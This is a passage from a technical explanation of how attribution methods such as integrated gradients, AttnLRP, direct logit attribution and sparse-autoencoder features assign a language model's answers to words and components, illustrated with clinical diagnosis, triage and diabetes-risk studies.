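Completeness fixes the sum of the word scores but not how to divide it among the words. Suppose the target is the smaller of two amounts of evidence, 1 from "fever" and 3 from "crackles", and both amounts are 0 at the baseline. Along the straight path from the baseline to the input, the fever evidence is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives "fever" a score of 1 and "crackles" 0. A method based on Shapley values, which adds the words one at a time and averages over every order, gives each word 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and admit that preferring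 one result over the other seems somewhat subjective.

They also prove that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only integrated gradients always gives equal scores to inputs that play identical roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cautions that the method still depends on assumptions despite such proofs, since each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

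### Choosing a baseline

The baseline represents the absence of information, and the scores explain only the change in the target between the baseline and the real prompt. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the target is near zero. When the target is a contrast between two diagnoses, the model should be undecided between them at the baseline. Suppose "Pneumonia" leads by 2.0 on the real prompt. If it already leads by 1.4 at the baseline, the scores divide up only the remaining 0.6, and most of the model's preference goes unexplained. One forward pass on the baseline is enough to check for such a lead.

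However, a target score near zero is not enough to make an input a good baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a microscope, altered imperceptibly so that the network gives "elephant" a score of zero. If this photograph were the baseline, traces of the alteration would appear in the map.

For text, they use a vector of zeros at every position. No token has this vector, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is the limit of unimportance. In a translation system they set every token to zero except the start and end markers. Bau Lab's course notes list several alternatives:

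- The padding token, which developers use to fill up short inputs, is a real token, but some models never learn a useful vector for it.
- The average of all token vectors represents a typical token, though it too corresponds to no word.
- Random text consists of real tokens, but an unlucky sample may itself favor one of the diagnoses.

An auditor can also write a neutral text by replacing the patient's findings with vague words that take up the same number of tokens. Any token that is the same in both texts scores zero, because $x_t - x'_t$ is zero. This removes "The most likely diagnosis is" from the map, which helps when the question is about the findings. But a zero for "diagnosis" doesn't mean the word had no effect on the model's answer. If the vague words happen to describe a healthy patient, the map shows which words account for the difference between the model's output for this patient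 and its output for a healthy one.

With any baseline, the straight path to the input passes through vectors that don't correspond to any word, where the model may behave erratically. Bau Lab's notes describe a variant, Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients, that bends the path to stay closer to real token vectors.

### The number of steps and the cost

A program cannot evaluate the gradient at every point on the path, so it averages the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points. In the saturation example, the correct score is 1, and three points give 0.67, five give 0.8 and 25 give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores within 5 percent of $F(x) - F(x')$. They recommend checking the sum and adding steps if the error is too large. Their translation system needed 100 to 1,000 steps because it was highly nonlinear.

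The check is especially useful with a baseline of zeros. Because the model rescales its vectors, even a very short vector has almost the same effect as a full-length one. Much of the change may therefore happen near the start of the path, where evenly spaced points can miss it. A wrong sum shows that at least one word's score is wrong, but errors in different words can cancel, so some scores may be wrong even when the sum is correct.

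Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so a map with 50 steps takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient map. Researchers often use fewer steps. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) used 16 to save memory. For long documents, the method can still take less computation than deletion, which needs a separate forward pass for each token, or 2,000 passes for a 2,000-token discharge summary.

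### AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, needs only one backward pass and no path. It treats the target as a quantity of "relevance" and hands it back from layer to layer until it reaches the tokens. Suppose a number inside the model is $z_j = \sum_i x_i W_{ij}$, a weighted sum of inputs $x_i$. Each input then receives relevance in proportion to what it added:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

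The tiny $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 3 and 2 to $z_j$, so that $z_j$ is 5, and $z_j$ has a relevance of 10, the inputs receive relevances of 6 and 4.

Dividing each value's relevance by the value itself turns this formula into ordinary backpropagation. In a network made only of weighted sums, LRP therefore gives the same scores as gradient times input. LRP differs in how it treats other operations. Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP to handle these operations in transformers, because plain gradients become noisy in deep models and earlier versions of LRP handled attention poorly.

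AttnLRP passes relevance back unchanged through an activation function, which transforms one number at a time. An ordinary gradient would multiply the relevance by the function's slope, which may be close to zero. AttnLRP also passes relevance back unchanged through the rescaling step, treating the divisor as a constant. This prevents relevance from being lost to a constant term, as happens with gradient times input.

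Attention requires two further rules. Where a head multiplies an attention weight by the vector it copies (the value), AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. The weights come from a softmax over matching scores $s_i$, which measure how well each position fits what the head is looking for. AttnLRP carries the weights' relevance back through the softmax with a linear approximation:

$$R_{s_i} = s_i\Big(R_{a_i} - a_i \sum_j R_{a_j}\Big)$$

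where $a_i$ is the attention weight for position $i$ and $R_{a_i}$ its relevance. Part of the relevance goes to a constant term. Achtibat and colleagues defend this on the grounds that a softmax over $N$ positions gives each a weight of $1/N$ even when all the matching scores are zero.

An earlier method, CP-LRP, holds the attention weights fixed and sends all the relevance through the values, so it ignores a word's influence on where a head attends. If "diagnosis" makes a head attend to "crackles" but contributes nothing to what the head copies, CP-LRP assigns "diagnosis" no relevance at that head, whereas AttnLRP can assign it some.

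When a method credits this influence, its scores may no longer add up to the target. *HiLRP* (2026) found that, in image transformers, AttnLRP kept only 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 when the attention weights were fixed. It therefore describes AttnLRP's maps as a heuristic that enhances contrast, not a decomposition of the logit. Achtibat and colleagues count the relevance in constant terms as preserved, but an auditor cannot assign it to any word. *Revisiting LRP* finds that relevance is also lost because earlier LRP methods for transformers give none to the signals that encode word order. Unless the scores add up to roughly the target, an auditor shouldn't read a score of 0.6 as 0.6 units of log-odds.

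*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) raises the more basic objection that LRP scores can depend on how a developer arranged the computation. Take the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, equal splitting gives the three factors 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. The function and its gradients are the same in both cases, so gradient and integrated gradients scores do not change, and setting any one factor to zero always removes the full 24. The paper also argues that the linear approximation of the softmax fails when the matching scores are large but similar, because attention is then spread evenly and the slopes reveal little, even though removing a word could have a large effect.

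AttnLRP has the practical advantage of scoring the model's internal neurons in the same pass. Achtibat and colleagues gave Phi-1.5, a small language model, the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which it completed with "Arctic". They used the scores to find a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron for sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store.

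### Grad-ELLM

Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan introduced in 2026, combines gradients with attention and leaves out the journey back to the input vectors. At each layer it looks only at what attention brings to the decision token. For position $i$ and layer $k$ the score is

$$H_i^{(k)} = \max\Big(0,\; \lambda_i^{(k)} \sum_c w_c^{(k)} v_{ic}^{(k)}\Big)$$

Here $v_i^{(k)}$ is the value vector at position $i$, and $c$ indexes its entries. The slope $w_c^{(k)}$ measures how the answer's logit responds to entry $c$ of the attention output, and $\lambda_i^{(k)}$ measures how strongly the decision token matches position $i$. The method adds these scores over selected layers and normalizes the total.

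For $\lambda$, Huang and Chan used the matching scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, instead of the model's real attention weights. Real weights often concentrate on a few positions, which would leave most words with a score near zero. The rescaled scores produce a smoother map, but they are not the weights the model used.

Taking the maximum with zero at each layer, before adding the layers, discards all evidence against the answer. A word that contributes 0.6 at one layer and −0.5 at another gets 0.6 instead of 0.1. With "Pneumonia" minus "Bronchitis" as the target, words that favor bronchitis do not appear on the map, and the auditor has to compute a second map with the sign reversed to find them.

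Grad-ELLM can also credit a word that didn't supply the information. By the middle layers, attention may already have moved information from "crackles" to "exam". If the decision token then reads that information from the position of "exam", Grad-ELLM credits "exam". Gradients with respect to the input vectors avoid this problem because they trace the information back through all the layers to the word it came from.

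### Jacobian Scopes

*Jacobian Scopes* keeps the gradient norm and changes the target. The method takes the final vector $y$ at the decision token, after the last rescaling, and measures how far each input token can push it in a chosen direction $v$:

$$\text{Influence}_t = \left\| v^\top \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} \right\|_2$$

One backward pass gives the scores for all tokens. Semantic Scope, one of three choices of $v$, uses the answer's own vector from the unembedding matrix, so the score equals the gradient norm of the answer's logit. In one example, it traced a small Llama model's prediction that a person was "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and its prediction of "conservative" to "the South".

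Fisher Scope looks for the words that most change the whole distribution of answers. The usual measure of such a change, the KL divergence, is zero for the unaltered prompt and cannot be negative, so its slope there is also zero and a plain gradient would give every word a score of zero. Fisher Scope therefore uses the curvature, which depends on the matrix

$$M = \sum_k p_k (w_k - \bar w)(w_k - \bar w)^\top$$

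where $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$, $w_k$ its unembedding vector and $\bar w$ the average of these vectors weighted by probability. The direction $v$ is the one along which the vectors of the likely answers differ most. The model's output already provides everything needed to compute $M$, so the method still takes only one backward pass through the network.

If only "Pneumonia" and "Bronchitis" have any probability, that direction is the difference between their vectors, and Fisher Scope ranks the words exactly as the norm of the contrastive gradient does. Fisher Scope is more useful when the model spreads its probability over many diagnoses and the auditor has no obvious rival to choose. *Jacobian Scopes* illustrates this with a line of Dante that can be translated in many ways, so choosing any single next word to map would be arbitrary.

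Temperature Scope explains the model's confidence. Lengthening $y$ without changing its direction multiplies all the logits by the same factor. With the earlier logits of 6, 4 and 3, a factor of 1.5 raises the probability of "Pneumonia" from 84 to 94 percent without changing the order of the answers. With $v$ along $y$, the score therefore measures how strongly each word can affect this factor. In a clinical prompt, words such as "possible" or "confirmed" might score highly, although neither points to a disease. Because the score is a norm, it doesn't show whether a word makes the model more or less certain.

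### Gradients that point to layers

Weight saliency, with which Marinescu and colleagues mapped medical knowledge, uses gradients with respect to the model's weights, which are the same for every prompt. They computed

$$\frac{\partial \log \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the expected text, and $w$ is a weight. They averaged the result over all the attention and feed-forward weights in a layer, and then over many prompts about the same kind of medical knowledge.

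These averages cannot show which words mattered. A layer applies the same weights at every token position, so the gradient for a weight already adds up the contributions of "fever", "crackles" and every other token. Averaging over prompts also combines gradients from different patients. The result is a score for each layer, which indicates where small changes to the weights would affect the loss most. The highest scores were in the last layers of Gemma3-27B and MedGemma-27B, in the first layer of Qwen-32B and in layers 15 to 22 of GPT-OSS-120B.

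A high score does not prove that a layer stores medical knowledge. Marinescu and colleagues therefore combined weight saliency with three other techniques, including removing whole layers. They suggest that developers use the resulting maps to choose which layers to retrain when correcting a bias in a medical model or removing knowledge from it.

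## Splitting the answer's logit among parts of the model

Unlike weight saliency, direct logit attribution can show which parts of the model favored "Pneumonia" for one patient. It divides the logit of one answer to one prompt into the amounts that each attention head and feed-forward layer adds. Dividing each head's amount again among the positions it attends to is a step toward identifying which words of the prompt drove the answer.

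### The logit as a sum

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final vector at the decision token is a sum:

$$x = e + \sum_i a_i + \sum_l m_l$$

In the pneumonia prompt, $e$ is the vector of the token "is", $a_i$ is the output of attention head $i$, and $m_l$ is the output of the feed-forward network in layer $l$. Leaving normalization aside for a moment, the logit of "Pneumonia" is the inner product of $x$ with the answer's column in the unembedding matrix, its output direction $u$, and it splits into the same terms:

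$$u \cdot x = u \cdot e + \sum_i u \cdot a_i + \sum_l u \cdot m_l$$

Each term on the right is one component's direct contribution. To explain the lead of "Pneumonia" over "Bronchitis", the auditor replaces $u$ with the direction for "Pneumonia" minus the direction for "Bronchitis". Suppose the vectors have only two numbers and this difference is (1, −2). A head that adds (0.6, −0.3) contributes 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 to the lead, while a feed-forward layer that adds (0.4, 0.5) contributes 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6.

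*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes direct logit attribution as an extension of the "logit lens", which applies the unembedding matrix to the unfinished vector after an earlier layer to see which answer has the highest logit at that point. Direct logit attribution computes each part's contribution separately, rather than their total up to a given layer. Both methods need only a forward pass.

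### The final normalization

Before the unembedding, the model rescales the final vector. In most current models this step divides the vector by its root mean square, $\rho$, and multiplies each number by a learned gain, $\gamma$:

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector. Since $\rho$ depends on all the components together, it does not split into a sum. The usual solution is to record the value of $\rho$ when the model runs on the prompt and then treat it as a constant, which turns the normalization into what *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) calls a fixed linear map. The lead of answer $a$ over answer $b$ becomes

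$$z_a - z_b = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(w \cdot e + \sum_i w \cdot a_i + \sum_l w \cdot m_l\Big), \qquad w = \gamma \odot (u_a - u_b)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. This is an identity, because $\rho$ is the value that the model really used. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, checked it on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. The sum of the contributions differed from the model's own lead by less than 0.05 units of log-odds on average. Older models such as GPT-2 also subtract the vector's mean, which is a linear step, and add a fixed vector whose contribution belongs to no component.

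With $\rho$ fixed, the shares still add up to the correct total, but a component's share can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose one component's output is exactly half of the final vector and "Pneumonia" leads by 2.0. The component's share is 1.0, but removing it would halve both the vector and $\rho$, leaving the lead at 2.0. *READ* (2026), a method for explaining video models, addresses this by averaging the gradient of the normalized logit as each block adds its output, much as integrated gradients averages along a path. In its experiments, 32 to 44 percent of the answer's output direction reflected only the vector's length.

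### Direct and indirect effects

A component can also affect the answer by changing what later layers compute. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes this, without the normalization, as

$$\text{logits} = W_U\big(a + R(a)\big) = W_U\, a + W_U\, R(a)$$

where $a$ is a head's output, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $R(a)$ is everything that the later layers add. The first term is the head's direct effect. The second contains its indirect effect, which direct logit attribution credits to the later components instead.

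Splitting the logit this way can make a component look too important. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes an early component that adds some amount to a logit and a later one that removes 70 percent of that amount. If the early component's direct contribution is 1.0, the later one removes 0.7, so the logit would fall by only 0.3 without the early component.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found that in a four-layer model, six of the eight heads in the third layer together erased about 91 percent of what one head in the first layer had written. They gave the model "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which it completed with "bottom". Direct logit attribution gave the early head a score favoring "bottom" over "top". When the researchers fed that head unrelated text, its score stayed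 the same, so the head could not have been using the sentence about the cupboard. They studied only one head in one small model, but they recommend always adding activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run of the model into another and records how the answer changes.

Logit attribution can also overlook a component that supplies the information but adds little to the logit directly. Gao and Gao gave Qwen3-4B twelve example sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" for pleasant ones and "bar" for unpleasant ones, followed by a new sentence to label. About ninety heads in the upper layers retrieve the labels of examples that match the new sentence. Most of these heads are in layers 21 to 29, where attention directly contributed only 0.14 of the correct label's average lead of 0.68. Attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66, and the late feed-forward layers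 reduced the lead by 0.11.

An auditor who relied on these figures would credit the last six layers with the answer and miss much of the contribution of twenty retrieval heads. When the researchers copied those heads' outputs from a matched prompt, in which one example sentence belonged to the other class, this reproduced 60 percent of the difference between the two prompts' leads. Only about a third of that effect went straight to the logits, and later heads and feed-forward layers relayed the rest. The same experiment found no such relay in Llama-3.2-3B, so the size of the error depends on the model.

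Gao and Gao also found that no head in Qwen3-4B contributed more than 0.2 directly. When they reversed the correct answer, it took 14 heads to account for half of the change in the lead and 46 to account for 80 percent. A search for the one head responsible for "Pneumonia" could fail because that answer, too, may depend on many heads.

### Where gradients and direct attribution meet

Gradient times input uses the vectors that enter the model, but the same product works at any layer. The auditor multiplies the residual vector at each position by the target's gradient at that vector, a method often called gradient times activation. After the last layer, only the normalization and the unembedding remain. With $\rho$ held fixed, the target is $F = w \cdot x_T / \rho$, where $x_T$ is the final vector at the decision token. Its gradient is $g_T = w/\rho$, and therefore

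$$x_T \cdot g_T = \frac{w \cdot x_T}{\rho} = F$$

The product for a single component's output $c$ is $w \cdot c/\rho$, which is exactly the component's direct contribution. So at the last layer, gradient times activation and direct logit attribution are the same calculation.

At an earlier layer, the gradient has a second part, which comes from the paths through later layers. Multiplying a component's output by the full gradient gives its direct contribution plus an estimate of its indirect effect. This estimate has the weaknesses of any gradient method, including saturation.

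At the last layer's output, the gradient is zero at every position except the decision token, so a map computed there can highlight only that token. No attention step follows, and the normalization and unembedding treat each position separately. Changing the vector at "crackles" would alter the model's prediction of the word after "crackles", but it could not affect the prediction after "is".

Even that token disappears if the auditor lets ordinary backpropagation run through the normalization. The gradient is then

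$$g_T = \frac{1}{\rho}\left(w - \frac{w \cdot x_T}{\|x_T\|^2}\, x_T\right)$$

and its product with $x_T$ is zero. This is the same effect that weakens gradient times input at the model's earlier rescaling steps. It holds for any target computed from the logits, apart from a trace left by the tiny constant that models add to avoid dividing by zero. The nearly empty last-layer map that Liu and colleagues obtained for a diabetes prompt is therefore what the architecture predicts, whatever the model did with the patient's numbers.

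### From positions back to words

A head's output is itself a sum over positions, so its direct contribution splits again. Position $j$ contributes

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\, a_{T,j}\, \big(x_j W_{OV}\big) \cdot w$$

where $a_{T,j}$ is the attention weight from the decision token to position $j$, and $x_j$ is the vector there after the layer's own normalization, whose scale is also fixed. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) adds up such terms over whole spans of a prompt to compare how much two sources of text contribute to the next token. A medical auditor could compare the patient's description with the list of answer options in the same way. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) warns that these direct scores are biased for heads in early layers.

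Like Grad-ELLM's scores, however, these belong to positions, whose vectors may already hold information from other words. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, therefore combined the split with an estimate of how much each position's vector owes to each input word. They call the result ALTI-Logit. It treats every vector as a mixture of the vectors one layer below, with shares that add up to one. Multiplying the tables of shares from successive layers gives $m_{j,s}^{l-1}$, the share of input word $s$ in the vector that enters layer $l$ at position $j$. The word's score is

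$$\text{score}_s = \sum_l \sum_j m_{j,s}^{l-1}\, \Delta_j^l$$

where $\Delta_j^l$ is the direct contribution of position $j$ at layer $l$. In their example, a model predicts "time" after "Once upon a". The second and third positions contribute 10 and 4 to the logit. If "upon" makes up half of the second vector and a quarter of the third, its score is 5 + 1 = 6.

Ferrando and colleagues tested the method on sentences in which a known word determines the correct continuation, as Yin and Neubig had done. The table shows three of their results for GPT-2 XL. A score of 1 means the known word always ranked first, and the score would be 0.5 if it always ranked second.

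| Method | Distant subject and verb | Recalling a name | Noun after a passive verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Gradient norm | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Gradient times input | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Deletion | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Random order | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

In the first column, where the subject is about 16 tokens before the end, ALTI-Logit did clearly better. Clinical prompts often have a similar gap between a symptom and the answer. The gradient norm did better in the third column, where a verb such as "hated" requires a person rather than an object. All these figures measure agreement with a rule of grammar, and the model may also have relied on other words.

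ALTI-Logit has two weaknesses that matter for diagnosis. First, it divides credit by how much of a vector comes from each word, regardless of what that part contains. If "crackles" makes up a fifth of the vector at "exam" but supplies everything in it that favors pneumonia, "crackles" still gets only a fifth of the credit. Second, it doesn't divide the feed-forward layers' contributions at the decision token among the words, so the word scores do not add up to the logit. If one of those layers raises the pneumonia logit because fever, cough and crackles occur together, the word scores omit that contribution. Ferrando and colleagues recommend using ALTI-Logit as a debugging tool alongside other methods.

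### Sparse-autoencoder features

A single head or layer may handle many topics, which makes its contribution hard to interpret. Researchers therefore also split the residual vector by content, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rebuild the vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a list of many thousands:

$$x \approx b + \sum_f a_f\, d_f$$

Each direction $d_f$ is a feature, $a_f$ is its activation, and $b$ is a constant. On any given token, most features have zero activation. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it most. One feature of Google's Gemma 3 4B, for instance, responds strongly to "blood" in "white blood cell count". A feature's direct contribution to an answer is $a_f\, d_f \cdot u$, by the same reasoning as for a head.

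The part of the vector that the autoencoder doesn't rebuild belongs to no feature, so an auditor should report its size. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), which splits the answers' output direction into features instead of the residual vector, lists the unrebuilt part as a separate entry. In one example, that part contributed 0.09 of a lead of about 4.3.

### Sixty triage cases with and without answer letters

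Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) used sparse-autoencoder features to study why models triage the same patients differently when they must choose a lettered option than when they answer freely. They tested Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B on 60 short patient descriptions in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*

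For the main analysis, each model received every vignette in two versions with identical clinical text. One version contained only that text, and the other added 50 to 60 tokens asking for a single letter: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency room now. In half the cases, either of two neighboring answers counted as correct.

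Gemma 4B's accuracy fell from 71.7 percent in free text to 55.0 percent with letters. Accuracy rose from 71.7 to 81.7 percent for Gemma 12B and from 68.3 to 75.0 percent for Qwen, though the difference for Qwen could be due to chance. In 14 cases, Gemma 4B was right in free text but wrong with letters, and in 13 of these it chose B when the answer was C. Its accuracy rose to 69.8 percent when the researchers tried every other assignment of letters to options, so the original answer key seems to explain most of the drop.

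The researchers then looked for information about urgency inside the models. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the features whether emergency care was an acceptable answer, as it was in 28 of the 60 cases. They measured its success by ROC-AUC, the probability that it scores a random emergency case higher than a random other case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Vignette, letters | Vignette, free text | Decision token, letters | Decision token, free text |
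|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

A probe could easily read emergency status from the vignette in all three models. The two formats gave similar results there, as expected, because tokens in the vignette cannot attend to text added after it. The signal was weaker at the decision token, significantly so in Gemma 12B and Qwen. But it was about as weak without the letters as with them, so this drop cannot explain why the two formats lead to different answers. The comparison between the vignette and the decision token also favors the vignette, where the probe could use each feature's highest activation over the whole text instead of its value at a single token.

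For the logit attribution, the researchers had identified three features per model that respond to medical text and rarely to other text. These features peaked inside the vignette in at least 98 percent of cases. At the decision token before the letter, all three were inactive in all 60 cases in every model, so their direct contribution to the letters was zero. In the two Gemma models, the researchers sorted the remaining active features by whether they peaked on the vignette or on the added answer-format text, and computed each group's share of the contributions.

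| Model | Features | Share of all contributions, ignoring sign | Share of the chosen letter's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Medical (three) | 0% | 0% |
| | Peak on answer format | 93.2% | 115.0% |
| | Peak on vignette | 6.8% | −15.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Medical (three) | 0% | 0% |
| | Peak on answer format | 91.9% | 77.4% |
| | Peak on vignette | 8.1% | 22.6% |

The first column of percentages includes contributions that raise all four letters equally, as "diagnosis" did for the two diseases in the earlier example, so it is not proof that the models ignored the symptoms. The last column uses a contrastive target, the chosen letter's lead over the runner-up. Features that peak on the vignette supplied more than a fifth of that lead in Gemma 12B. In Gemma 4B, they reduced the lead on balance, so the other group's share exceeds 100 percent.

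The answer-format text was also the same for every patient. A model that used only this text would have given every patient the same letter and could not have matched Gemma 12B's 82 percent accuracy, so information about the patient must have reached the answer. Some of that information may be in the features that peak on the answer format. For example, a feature that signals "the emergency option fits this patient" might well peak on the words of that option and so count as answer format.

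The zero for the medical features has a similar explanation. Suppose a head attends to "chest pain" in the vignette, where a medical feature is active, and adds a vector to the decision token that favors option D. Direct attribution assigns credit to the features in that new vector and none to the medical feature, even if the head would have added a very different vector without it. The medical feature's effect is indirect, like that of the retrieval heads in Gao and Gao's experiments.

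The researchers also measured before the final layer, at layer 29 of 34 in Gemma 4B and layer 31 of 48 in Gemma 12B. Attention heads in later layers could still carry information from the vignette to the decision token, especially in Gemma 12B, where a third of the layers remained. The calculation also omits the final normalization and the part of the vector that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct, about 14 percent in Gemma and 34 percent in Qwen.

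Using a second tool, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found clinical content at the decision token, where the medical features were inactive. They applied a natural-language autoencoder, which turns a residual vector into a written description, to layer 32 of Gemma 12B. All 60 descriptions at that token were mainly about the multiple-choice format, with medical content as a secondary subject.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues say that their attribution does not measure causes. They also tried to change Gemma 4B's answers directly by removing the three features most closely tied to the answer format and, separately, by shifting the model's vectors toward their free-text values. At most 2 of the 60 answers changed.

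## What has been found on diagnosis, risk, drug and dose questions

Fraile Navarro and colleagues attributed triage answers to features inside the models, while Liu and colleagues scored the words of the prompt in questions about diabetes risk. Liu's team used the 768 records of the Pima Indians Diabetes dataset, a public dataset of women aged 21 and over. Each record lists eight attributes, such as age, plasma glucose and body mass index (BMI), and whether the woman developed diabetes within five years.

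The researchers turned each record into a short text and asked four open models for one word, HIGH or LOW. The models were Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, where the last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Some prompts also stated how serious it would be to miss a future case compared with raising a false alarm.

### One patient's map

The published maps come from Llama-3.1-70B, using a prompt that describes a 50-year-old woman with six prior pregnancies, a BMI of 33.6, and a plasma glucose of 148 mg/dL two hours after a sugar drink. Liu and colleagues computed gradient-times-activation scores for the log-odds of HIGH over LOW at layers 0, 29 and 79 of the model's 80 layers.

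At layer 0, the scores were scattered over the prompt. High-impact tokens included "diabetes", "pregnancies", "plasma", "glucose", "148", "Hg" and "pedigree" (from "diabetes pedigree function", a score for family history). Except for "148", these tokens all come from wording that the researchers used for every patient, with only singular and plural forms varying. The word "glucose" may well matter, because it identifies what the 148 measures, but it cannot explain why the model rates this woman's risk higher than another woman's, since both prompts contain it.

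The list may also favor some measurements over others. Llama-3.1 keeps up to three digits together, so the glucose reading "148" is a single token, whereas the BMI "33.6" becomes "33", "." and "6". If both measurements had the same total score, the BMI's score would be split across three tokens, and it might be that none of them stood out.

By layer 29, different tokens had high scores, and the size of the high scores had changed. A score at this depth belongs to a position whose vector already holds information from earlier words. Liu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the vector at the decision token. Shortly after layer 29, from about layer 31, these predicted the patient's risk and the model's coming answer with close to their peak accuracy. At layer 79 the map was almost empty, as expected from the architecture.

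### Declaring the two errors equally costly

Liu and colleagues made a second set of maps after adding one sentence that gave equal weight to missing a future case and raising a false alarm. Most scores looked similar, but several tokens, including "148" and "diabetes", moved from HIGH towards LOW.

The model encodes the glucose reading the same way in both prompts. The added sentence comes after the patient's description, so "148" cannot attend to it, and the residual vector there is the same at every layer. The score is the product of this vector and the gradient, so the whole change in score must come from the gradient, which depends on how later positions use the number.

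Decision theory would not predict such a change. If $C_{FN}$ is the cost of a missed case and $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm, answering HIGH has the lower expected cost whenever the probability of diabetes exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, this threshold is 50 percent. If a missed case is 20 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 5 percent. The evidence about the patient stays the same, so a model could account for the new threshold by subtracting the same amount from every patient's log-odds. The slope at "148" would then stay the same, and only the words of the added sentence would account for the shift. The slope at "148" did change, which suggests that the sentence also altered the effect of the glucose reading. It doesn't prove this, because a slope in a nonlinear model can change even when the effect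 of the whole word barely does.

The shift measured over all 768 patients is much stronger evidence that the sentence about equal costs matters. The table shows how often each model answered HIGH when the prompt did not mention costs, and how far adding that sentence shifted the result for the median patient.

| Model | HIGH, later diabetes | HIGH, no diabetes | Median shift in log-odds | Odds of HIGH multiplied by |
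|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 98% | 72% | −0.375 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 51% | −0.250 | 0.78 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95% | 62% | −0.375 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 53% | −1.125 | 0.32 |

All four models leaned towards HIGH at first, as if they considered a missed case the worse error, as clinicians usually do. A shift towards LOW is therefore reasonable when the prompt says both errors are equally bad. In Llama-3.1-70B, the median shift would lower a patient's probability of HIGH from 90 percent to about 75 percent, so the model's answer would still be HIGH.

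The map and the measured shift agree in direction. But gradient-times-activation scores don't add up to the log-odds, so the map cannot show how much of the −1.125 shift passed through "148". The paper's discussion mentions attribution patterns across all the patients, while its methods describe the comparison of the maps as illustrative, not a statistical test. The researchers measured the shift without gradients, by running each patient's prompt with and without the sentence and comparing the outputs.

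### Twenty breast cancer cases

Foppen and colleagues (2026) asked whether token scores could make small models traceable enough for clinical use. They ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B with Captum 0.7, an attribution library, on a consumer graphics card, using 20 breast cancer cases from a public dataset. They report that the tokens with high scores corresponded to the clinical factors they expected.

It is unclear what a high score means, because the abstract calls the method "perturbation-based integrated gradients", which combines two different families. Perturbation methods remove or replace words and run the model again, while integrated gradients relies on the slopes of the model's output. Captum offers both. The two can give very different scores for the same word, especially when the model's response to it is saturated.

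Foppen and colleagues conclude that small models can provide the traceability that regulators require, but they caution that the scores are statistical associations and that causal clinical reasoning needs more research. A match with expected factors is evidence that a map is plausible, but the model could still recommend the wrong treatment. Its map could highlight the tumor's size and the patient's age simply because these words belong in any breast cancer case. Twenty cases are also too few to rule out frequent failures. Even if all 20 maps had been right, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the failure rate would be 14 percent.

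### Diagnoses and drugs by layer

Marinescu and colleagues covered diagnosis, drug choice and dose in one study of five models, but they calculated saliency scores for layers rather than words. For diagnosis, they used the pneumonia prompt. For drug choice, they described a patient with high LDL cholesterol and atherosclerotic disease and asked, "What drug should the patient take?" The expected answer was "Atorvastatin", a statin used to lower cholesterol. For dose, they wrote that a patient had taken 5 mg of amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, and asked, "Will the patient be alive or dead?"

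Scores for layers cannot show whether "fever" influenced an answer more than "crackles", or "LDL" more than "atherosclerotic". *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) argues more broadly that mechanistic tools typically cannot explain how specific inputs contribute to a prediction.

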